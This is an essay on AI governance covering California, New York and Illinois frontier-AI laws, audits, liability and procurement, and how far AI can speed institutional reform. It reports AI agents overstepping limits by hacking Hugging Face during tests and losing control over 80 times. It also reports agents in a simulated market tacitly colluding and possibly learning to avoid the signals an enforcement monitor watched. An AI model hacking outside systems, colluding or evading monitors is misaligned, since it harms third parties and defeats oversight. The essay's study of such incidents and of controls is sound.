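| Illinois SB 315 | Sets similar duties and adds yearly audits | 2025–26 session | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Lets the state approve expert evaluators | 21 February 2025 | 9 September 2026 | 1 January 2027, with criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
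| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors | February 2025 | 9 September 2026 | Register due by 1 December 2027, compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Places outside evaluators inside the companies | No bill | September 2026 | No legal date |
| White House accord | Records six companies' promises on internal controls and audits | No bill | 29 September 2026 | No legal force |

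### Company promises and charters

The quickest change is a promise by a company, because only its managers have to agree to it. It works through reputation, since a firm that breaks its promise may lose staff, customers and the trust of regulators. But the same managers can withdraw it, as Anthropic's did with the pledge to pause. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine leading AI companies, recently warned that many developers were quietly retreating from their safety commitments.

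On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could examine models during training and testing, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, instead of waiting for a finished product. Outsiders would know the promise had failed if the evaluators complained that the company had refused them access, but they might not find out if the company can veto what the evaluators publish.

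Seventeen days later, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that Trump called it a way for the companies to "self-police". A voluntary promise may still have some legal use, because a company that advertises safety practices it doesn't follow may be deceiving the public. California is now making such a claim against OpenAI.

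A charter is harder to abandon if someone outside the company can enforce it. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, under the control of a nonprofit foundation. In return, OpenAI agreed that its directors would put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns on safety questions, and that a safety committee could stop a release. These rules were in place when the agents attacked Hugging Face nine months later, but the power to stop releases did not prevent an accident during a test. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but outsiders can't tell whether the charter influenced that decision.

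### Disclosure and incident reporting

California's SB 53 changes AI companies' incentive to withhold safety information. It covers developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model's safety before release, and tell the state's emergency office about critical incidents within 15 days, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

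Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's first, broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, took effect a year after it was introduced and nearly two years after SB 1047 was introduced.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers face Collingridge's choice between acting too early and acting too late, so the law makes companies supply evidence that legislators can use to write better rules. A fair test of SB 53 is therefore whether officials learn things they would otherwise have missed.

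At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. The Institute for Law & AI finds it "far from clear" whether the attack met the definitions in the California, New York and Illinois laws. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators instead. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener blames the veto.

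The correction began quickly, much as Popper would have hoped. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI was asking for a stronger version of a law it had opposed by 24 August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates that opposition to 2024, before SB 53 existed, so the bill OpenAI opposed was probably SB 1047. OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security.

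California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave officials until 16 November to recommend changes, including a wider definition of incidents. They proposed that companies report critical incidents within 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The proposal came four months after the attack. The change needs a new law, which legislators could not introduce before 7 December.

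In the meantime, an older power, the subpoena, produced more information. California's attorney general served one on OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The company may count incidents differently. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

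Aviation has used incident reports for much longer. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and survived, but the warning was not shared outside United. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation, and the regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report unintentional violations.

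Denmark gave air traffic controllers similar protection in 2001, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. So the design of a reporting duty can change behaviour a great deal. The effect of this protection on accidents is harder to isolate, because aircraft and training improved at the same time.

SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns. Legislators narrowed this protection in late amendments, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The November report recommends extending the protection to contractors and former employees.

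Nobody has yet shown that SB 53 changed how a developer trains or tests its models. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the group's reading of the framework. Since each company writes its own framework, it can avoid such disputes by writing a vaguer one.

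### Audits and licensed private evaluators

Illinois copied most of its law from California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but it was the first state to require outside audits. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The first audits will come too late for a harm in June 2027 and at most five months before one in June 2028.

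California started by regulating AI auditors. Under AB 1405, they must register with the state and stay financially independent of the companies they audit. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher grade for organisations with proven expertise in AI risks. Neither law requires developers to be audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

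Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose going further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate for some kind of accident. It would then license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The regulators would choose their own methods and compete for clients, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the outcomes.

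This answers the premise about speed, because legislators would set goals that can last for years while private regulators could revise their tests every month. But a company could look for the most lenient regulator, much as banks shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A government that can't measure the outcomes itself would not notice until something went wrong.

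Hadfield is one of four experts who advised on California's November report, whose proposals resemble a regulatory market. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces that the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed evaluators would turn the standards into tests and send the state their full findings. The plan has no legal force until legislators act on it.

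The report also suggests that state officials might assign evaluators to companies, which now usually pick their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and three co-authors studied 473 industrial plants that had to pay for pollution audits. At a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. Auditors at the other plants often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors in the first group were 80% less likely to report such a plant as compliant,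 and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things together, so random assignment alone might achieve less. Pollution is also much easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive.

Evaluators can change companies' behaviour without legal authority. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, began to test cars by crashing the front corner on the driver's side into a barrier. Manufacturers redesigned many models to earn a good rating. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings, and only one did equally well. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the side that the institute tested. The institute then began to rate the passenger's side too. AI developers will probably respond to audits in the same way, so auditors need to be free to change their tests without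 warning.

Audits also have a threshold of the kind Schulman described. A few overworked evaluators with limited access would produce reports that look reassuring but contain little information. California's plan to approve evaluators before requiring audits therefore makes sense, though it adds to the delay.

The November report also proposes giving officials a power to shut down dangerous models, which would avoid several faults of the Fable 5 order. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would also have to choose the least restrictive measure that works and lift it once the danger had passed.

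### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on someone else. This can give developers a reason to look for dangers that regulators haven't thought of, but whether it does depends on what victims can prove and which kinds of harm the law covers.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If the company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume a defect. The court can also ease the burden of proof in very complex cases. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or time wasted on an app.

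The European Parliament and the member states' governments had to agree to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, and each state then had to change its own law, so the process took more than four years. Only another EU law can undo the directive. The Commission also proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but withdrew it in 2025 after failing to get agreement. The revised Product Liability Directive applies only to products put on sale after 9 December 2026, so nobody can yet know how it affects developers.

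In the United States, attorneys general and courts can often act without new legislation. California's suit against OpenAI over Hugging Face uses the state's Unfair Competition Law and the much older law of public nuisance. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first suit by a state over the attacks. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others.

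The fine for unfair competition is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. But California courts can count by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total enormous. A court order to change how OpenAI runs its tests might matter more than a fine of either size. The state filed its suit four months after the attack, but a judgment could take years.

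California's new audit law, SB 813, also affects liability. It makes the fact that a developer had an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This gives companies a mild reason to pay for an audit that no law requires.

Insurers could strengthen the effect by charging careless developers more, but they need data on past claims to set premiums. Late in 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several US insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies. Insurers that refuse to cover AI put some pressure on businesses that use it, but they don't inspect anything or reward safer developers.

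Liability doesn't always improve safety. In 1994 Congress ended most manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once they were 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), found that accidents fell by about 14% when an aircraft passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Most users of an AI system have less control over it than a pilot has over a plane, so the result may not apply to AI. A liability rule works best when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm, and for an AI agent that may be the developer, the business that deployed it or the user.

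### Public procurement

A government can also use its own spending to change the incentives of companies that sell AI. In March 2026 Newsom told two state departments to recommend, within 120 days, certifications that sellers of AI products might need before the state buys from them. The sellers would have to explain their policies on matters such as privacy and civil rights. This change needs only the agreement of the governor and his departments, but Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor could withdraw the order just as easily.

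Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) describes the order as "legally modest in its ambition". The R Street Institute, which favours limited government, finds the order too strict. Its main complaint, in *California's AI Contradiction*, is that Newsom lacks the evidence he demanded when he vetoed SB 1047.

Government procurement has changed private markets before. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), they found that private developers in those cities also adopted the standard more often and more local architects and builders gained the relevant skills. An AI company, however, could sell the state a special version and leave its consumer product unchanged. An AI procurement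 policy would have failed if the certified features never appeared outside government contracts, which anyone could check by comparing the two products.

### Capture and federal override

An industry may support its own regulation because the law requires little of it. Legislators removed safety and liability provisions from SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). KultureGeek's *Deux nouvelles lois sur l'IA renforcent les audits et la sécurité* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported SB 813 and AB 1405.

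People also move between the two sides. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of Ziosi's co-authors, helped lead the 2025 study that gave California its "trust but verify" approach. He is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Dean Ball, who advised Ziosi and her co-authors, has joined OpenAI.

But industry was divided over SB 813. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists technology trade associations among the bill's opponents and AI safety groups among its supporters. An early draft gave certified developers a defence against some injury claims, but legislators replaced that provision with the much weaker wording about relevance. The companies' support for voluntary audits therefore proves little either way. Their lobbying on the November proposals will be more informative, because compulsory audits and shutdown orders could cost them a great deal.

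The federal government could undo the state laws. Trump issued an order in December 2025 that threatens to override them, according to the Governor of California's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025). A president can't repeal state laws by order, but Congress could replace them all with a weaker national law. Until it does, a few state legislatures have wide influence because leading developers are unlikely to give up their markets. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

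### Whether small reforms add up to joint redesign

Car safety is the best precedent for combining small reforms. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes an essay in which OpenAI's leaders liken AI safeguards to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. The US government required seat belts in new cars from 1968, but only about one American in seven wore them before states began requiring people to do so in 1984. More than nine in ten wear them now. Deaths per 100 million miles of driving fell from about 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. The rate had been falling before 1966, and medical care improved too, so the rules account for only part of the decline.

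The reforms also survived an attempt to undo them. In 1981 the Reagan administration revoked a rule that would have required airbags or automatic belts. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court found that the government had not justified its decision. Courts and insurers helped protect the reforms from the kind of pressure that worries proponents of the strong version. But the process took decades, and manufacturers never had to stop making money from cars.

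The measures on AI are the modest version of joint redesign. Several of them became law within two years, so the objection's premise about timing doesn't rule out reforms aimed at catastrophic accidents, though it is too early to say how much these laws will achieve. None of them requires the market, the company and the regulator to agree on what people value.

They also do little about the attention problem in *Full-Stack Alignment*. CalMatters notes that the November report deals only with catastrophic risk. The clearest exceptions concern children. In September Newsom signed AB 1709, which bans addictive features for users under 16 on covered platforms, and SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. No measure in the table makes it less profitable to waste adult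 users' time.

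## What AI can and cannot speed up in designing institutions

Supporters of joint redesign respond to the premise about speed by arguing that AI will make reform faster too. Full-stack alignment partly depends on this, because it would have AI representatives negotiate with companies in real time.

How much AI can speed up a reform depends on which steps take the most time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of how the United States allocates donated kidneys to patients on the waiting list. In the early 2000s, people began to ask whether the rules were fair to older patients, urgent cases and different demographic groups. After many rounds of public consultation, officials adopted a formula that weighs ten variables, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. By the paper's account, the process took 20 years. Writing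 down the formula can't have taken more than a small part of that time.

A reformer has to find out what people value, propose rules, predict what the rules would do, draft them, win the consent of those who could block them, and put them into effect. Researchers have tested AI mostly on the earlier steps.

### Finding out what people value

Moral graph elicitation, the method that full-stack alignment relies on most, has had one substantial test. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, recruited 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three difficult requests that a chatbot might receive, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed them about what a good answer should consider. If someone began with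 a slogan like "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to. It turned each participant's answers into a "values card", a short, editable list of things to attend to. Nearly all participants (97%) ended up with a card.

GPT-4 also wrote stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers found the winning values using PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, in which a link from a highly ranked page counts for more. Half the participants finished within 15 minutes.

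Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of participants agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win. The original question was narrower. Participants saw their own value next to one that people had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, and 89% thought theirs was in a fair position. The researchers didn't ask what participants thought of a model trained on the graph, or whether the right people had taken part. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, which may have encouraged people to agree.

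AI can collect detailed views from hundreds of people cheaply. But the participants were discussing how a chatbot should answer someone else, and none of them stood to lose money or a job. People may be less willing to call an outcome fair if it closes the factory where they work.

OpenAI funded this work through a 2023 programme in which ten teams designed ways for the public to influence AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the programme in *Bringing AI participation down to scale* and interviewed some of the teams. They found that the teams shared several largely unspoken assumptions. Moats and Ganguly encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. A company that pays for a consultation also usually decides whether to act on the result.

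The Habermas Machine is an AI system that helps people look for a position they can share. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of up to five wrote short opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in an election, and gave the group the leading statements. Members voted, criticised the winner and voted again on revised versions. Each question took about 15 minutes.

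*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest advantage in quality, but the AI also wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. Groups were less divided after the discussion. However, after members submitted criticisms, the AI tended to give minority opinions more weight than their share of the group. The designers had not chosen this behavior, though some people would want it in a mediator.

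When a group is large, people can't easily tell whether an AI summary of, say, 1,000 opinions includes some that the AI invented. In their 2026 review, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground in each, and then combining the results in two further rounds, so that people could check the statement at every level. The researchers still want to see this tested in real settings.

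Agreement may also be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus. A statement that everyone can accept may leave out the disagreement that a legislature most needs to know about.

A 2026 successor, Habermolt, removes the need for people to be present. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them, remembers their views and joins discussions for them. This makes it the closest existing system to the AI representatives in full-stack alignment. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) examined the platform when it had 159 agents and 140 discussions. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649 respectively. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory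 opened with the same words.

Only 33 opinions followed an interview, and differences between texts are an imperfect measure of how well each one represents its author. But agents with longer records of their users did not write more distinctive opinions, so more data may not solve the problem. Low and colleagues think the model's own view of a topic may be replacing the user's. If they are right, agents represent their users least faithfully when they work fastest. Users can correct what their agents have said, and a weekly email shows them the opinion most likely to misrepresent them, but this helps only if they read the email before someone acts on the result.

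Governments already use AI for a simpler version of this step. The British government's Incubator for AI built Consult, a tool that sorts replies to public consultations into themes. Its first live use was in 2025, on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and the government said the results were almost identical to those of officials. Later that year, the government reported that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

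The government estimates that AI tools for sorting consultation responses could save officials 75,000 days of analysis a year. In July 2025, the water review recommended abolishing the regulator, Ofwat. With AI, sorting the responses to the review took days, but replacing a regulator requires an Act of Parliament.

### Proposing rules and predicting their effects

Reformers have rarely lacked ideas. In *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?*, Parson, Lempert and colleagues (2019) had already imagined smaller social media platforms whose members set their own rules, and AI systems that bargain with ride-hailing companies on drivers' behalf. They also asked which business models and political conditions would sustain such arrangements.

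AI can search for good rules as well as suggest ideas when designers can state a goal and test many rules against it. *Human-centred Mechanism Design with Democratic AI* (Koster et al., 2022) describes a game in which four players received unequal amounts of money and decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund then grew, and a rule divided it among the players. The researchers recorded how people played and trained simulated players to imitate them. An AI system then tested rules on the simulated players to find one that would win their votes. The rule it found partly corrected the unequal start and gave less to players who kept their money. When new groups of people played the game, a majority preferred this rule to ones that humans had designed.

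In a 2025 follow-up by Koster and several of the same researchers, players could return part of what they received to a shared pool or keep it all. The AI system again found a rule that worked well with people. The researchers then studied the rule and wrote a simpler version they could explain, which players preferred. People who have to live under a rule may want to understand it, so the rule that scores best in a simulation isn't always the easiest to adopt.

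In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng and colleagues simulated workers who gathered materials, traded and built houses while an AI planner set their income taxes. The workers and the planner both learned by trial and error, and the workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. The planner's taxes scored 16% higher than a leading formula from economics on a combined measure of equality and productivity. But when people played a simplified version of the game, the AI's taxes did only about as well as the formula.

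*LLM Economist* (Karten and colleagues, 2025) replaces the simple workers with language models that play people drawn from US census data. These models can respond to a rule in words and for many different reasons, which should make them more realistic, but that depends on how well simulated people predict real people's behavior.

The evidence that AI can predict people's responses is better for averages than for individuals. In 2024, Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the US. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, where 1 is a perfect linear match. The same year, Park and colleagues used two-hour interviews to build simulations of 1,052 people. The simulations reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

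Peng, Toubia and colleagues got worse results from a harder test in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025). Across 19 new studies, the average correlation between people and their simulated counterparts was only about 0.2.

These tests mostly cover what people answer or choose within a few minutes. Someone designing an institution also needs to know how people will behave after years of looking for loopholes and hiring lawyers. The simulated workers in *The AI Economist* found a way around the tax because the simulation allowed it, but simulated people can't discover a loophole that the designer left out. AI prediction can therefore help a designer reject bad proposals early, but a pilot with real people is still necessary.

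### Drafting rules and checking the drafts

AI most obviously saves time in drafting. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, said afterwards that his colleagues would not have put it to a vote if he had told them.

Since then, governments have announced much larger plans. The United Arab Emirates said in 2025 that it expected AI to make lawmaking 70% faster. That figure was a target, and the country has fewer obstacles to passing laws than most because its elected representatives only advise on them. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations, and that officials expected drafts within minutes.

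There is less evidence that faster writing makes government work faster overall. In late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Britain's Department for Business and Trade found no good evidence in its own evaluation that the time saved had raised productivity. People may overestimate how much time they save, or spend it correcting the AI's output.

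Using AI can introduce errors into policy work. In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a A$440,000 report to the Australian government on penalties for welfare recipients. The report, partly produced with GPT-4o, cited academic works that didn't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A similar mistake in a regulation could waste more time than AI had saved, because US courts can strike down a rule if the agency's reasoning doesn't fit the evidence.

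### Why a faster draft barely shortens a reform

Suppose that a reform takes 48 months and that drafting takes six of them. If AI makes drafting ten times faster, the new total is

48 − 6 + (6 ÷ 10) = 42.6 months

The reform arrives about 11% sooner. Even if drafting took no time, the reform would still take 42 months. Speeding up one part of a task can't save more time than that part took, a point the computer scientist Gene Amdahl made about computers in 1967.

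A supporter can fairly answer that AI helps with more than drafting. The table shows a generous case, in which AI makes the first four steps ten times faster. The durations, in months, are made up for illustration.

| Step | Months without AI | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what people value | 4 | 0.4 |
| Proposing rules | 3 | 0.3 |
| Predicting effects | 3 | 0.3 |
| Drafting | 6 | 0.6 |
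| Winning consent | 18 | 18 |
| Putting the rules into effect | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 48 | 33.6 |

The reform now takes 30% less time, but that is still too slow to keep up with AI systems that change several times a year. To halve the original time, reformers would also have to cut the time spent on consent and implementation by 30%, from 32 months to 22.4.

If work on a law like the EU's AI Act began in June 2026, the same 30% reduction in time would mean that enforcement of its rules for general-purpose models started in February 2030 instead of September 2031. That would still be too late to prevent a harm in June 2028.

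AI might shorten the last two steps as well. Part of the search for agreement is finding wording that both sides can accept, which the Habermas Machine does. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested a related tool in online conversations between political opponents. One person in each pair saw AI suggestions for rephrasing a message and could use, change or ignore them. Their partners thought the conversations were better. Both people became more willing to let opponents express their views, though neither side's policy positions changed.

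Better conversation should help most when people misunderstand each other. It will help less when a reform would cost one side money. For example, a platform that earns its revenue from viewing time may oppose a reform because it understands that the reform would reduce that revenue.

Some people also distrust the tools. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes an experiment in which telling people that AI would help run a discussion made them less willing to take part, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The experiment didn't test how well the AI worked, but a consultation that AI sceptics avoid would give a misleading picture of public opinion, particularly on questions about AI.

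AI could speed up a good deal of implementation work, such as rewriting an agency's software or training its staff. It could also draft technical standards like those that held up the AI Act's high-risk duties, though the experts and companies on the committees would still have to agree on them. It would have done little to help the member states that were late in naming supervisory authorities, since they could have written the necessary documents in a day without it.

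### Markets whose participants are AI agents

An institution for AI agents can consist entirely of software, so designers can copy its rules and participants, run them as often as they like and change one rule at a time. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) want to use this to make groups of agents safer. They argue that an agent may ignore its training and instructions once it has a reason to, so designers should also set penalties and rewards so that good behaviour benefits the agent most.

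A companion paper tests the idea in a Cournot market, where firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as their total output rises. A firm that produces more sells more units but lowers the price for every firm, including itself.

For example, suppose two firms can both make goods A and B, and the price of each good is 100 minus half of its total output. The first firm makes A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the second firm has the opposite costs. If they compete in both goods, each good sells for about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444. If each firm makes only the good that is cheaper for it to produce, customers pay 70 for each good and each firm earns 1,800. The firms can divide the goods this way without ever discussing it.

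In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in charge of two such firms. The agents saw past prices and quantities and kept notes, but couldn't send each other messages. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs. They compared a market without rules, a market in which the agents' instructions banned collusion, and a market with enforcement.

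In the enforced market, a simple program looked for signs that the firms had divided the goods between them. It could issue a warning, then fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms that began to compete again could earn relief from penalties. All the rules were public. The design follows a condition for deterrence:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

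In the example above, dividing the market earns each firm about 356 extra per round. If the chance of a penalty is one half, the penalty has to be at least 711.

The researchers ran each kind of market 90 times and scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
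| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The incentive to collude remained, since the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines.

The researchers could also choose their rules by experiment, as the designers of the medical match had, whereas no legislature could do this with a competition law. They tried several rulebooks, retested the best ones on another family of models, varied individual parts, and fixed the final version before the main runs.

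But the result is less secure than it looks. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion mainly by how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each good. The enforcement program monitored the same two signs, so the agents may partly have learned to avoid showing them. Profits also fell, which suggests that competition increased, but fines account for some of the drop. The researchers acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms and no contracts leaves out much of real business.

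The differences between the simulation and human institutions matter even more. The program had access to every firm's exact output in every round, while a competition authority may spend years collecting evidence. The simulated firms couldn't lobby against the fines, appeal to a court or move to another market. They also had no say in the rules, so the experiment skipped the work of reaching agreement on them, which usually takes reformers longest.

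The method may still be useful where a company runs a marketplace for AI agents and can impose rules through its terms of service. The company could test a rule overnight and adopt it the next day. But it would need a reason to do so, and a company that takes a percentage of every sale may not mind high prices.

### Whether AI could improve collective reasoning

In *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, Douglas argues more broadly that almost nobody wants a global catastrophe, so if people cause one, it will be because they reasoned badly, failed to cooperate or couldn't steer their institutions. AI could help people do all three better. Past some threshold, a society might become good enough at solving problems to deal with new ones as they arise. Douglas thinks reaching this threshold might deserve higher priority than technical alignment.

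Much of the plan avoids the usual delays of reform. Developers can build tools for research, forecasting or negotiation without anyone's permission, and each tool can be useful even if the others are never built. Early progress may also lead to more, because people who reason better can better see the value of improving the tools. Douglas suspects that the models of 2025 were already good enough for the tools that everyone needs. More advanced models might be needed for international negotiations or the oversight of AI laboratories, but only a few people would have to use them.

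Douglas admits that adoption could be very difficult, especially in international coordination and democratic oversight. A small team can build an excellent negotiation assistant but can't make two governments use it. One commenter thinks Community Notes is probably the most successful recent tool of this kind. It runs on fairly simple algorithms, and it reached a large public because the owners of a platform adopted it, though they could also remove it.

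Another commenter writes that in 1980 the internet would have sounded like a much greater aid to cooperation than a chatbot, but that in practice it made some things better and others worse. A third commenter, who has been online since the early 1990s, remembers the early internet as surprisingly cooperative and thinks it deteriorated after Facebook began to optimise for engagement. On that account, the technology helped people cooperate until companies found a more profitable use for it, which is a point in favour of joint redesign.

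Douglas expects today's models to have mixed effects too, but he sees some advantages over the internet. A few companies control the most powerful AI, so there are fewer people to persuade. He also thinks the head of a leading AI company is more likely to worry about causing extinction than the head of a social media company is to worry about making the world somewhat worse. That may be true, but Anthropic's leaders worried about catastrophe and still dropped their pledge to pause.

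Better tools could also strengthen every side of a conflict at once. A commenter imagines a few factions, each internally peaceful and well informed, that are wrong about different things and "at each other's throats". In a dispute over an audit law, for example, supporters could use AI to draft the bill and predict objections, while the companies it covers use AI to draft amendments and prepare lawsuits. Small groups might gain more from cheap legal drafting because they can't afford many lawyers, but large companies could buy more computing power and already have better access to officials.

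Automated comments have already swamped one public consultation. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student had submitted using software. Language models make such comments harder to recognise, because each one can be worded differently. AI may not save officials any time if they need it to read comments that other people have generated with AI.

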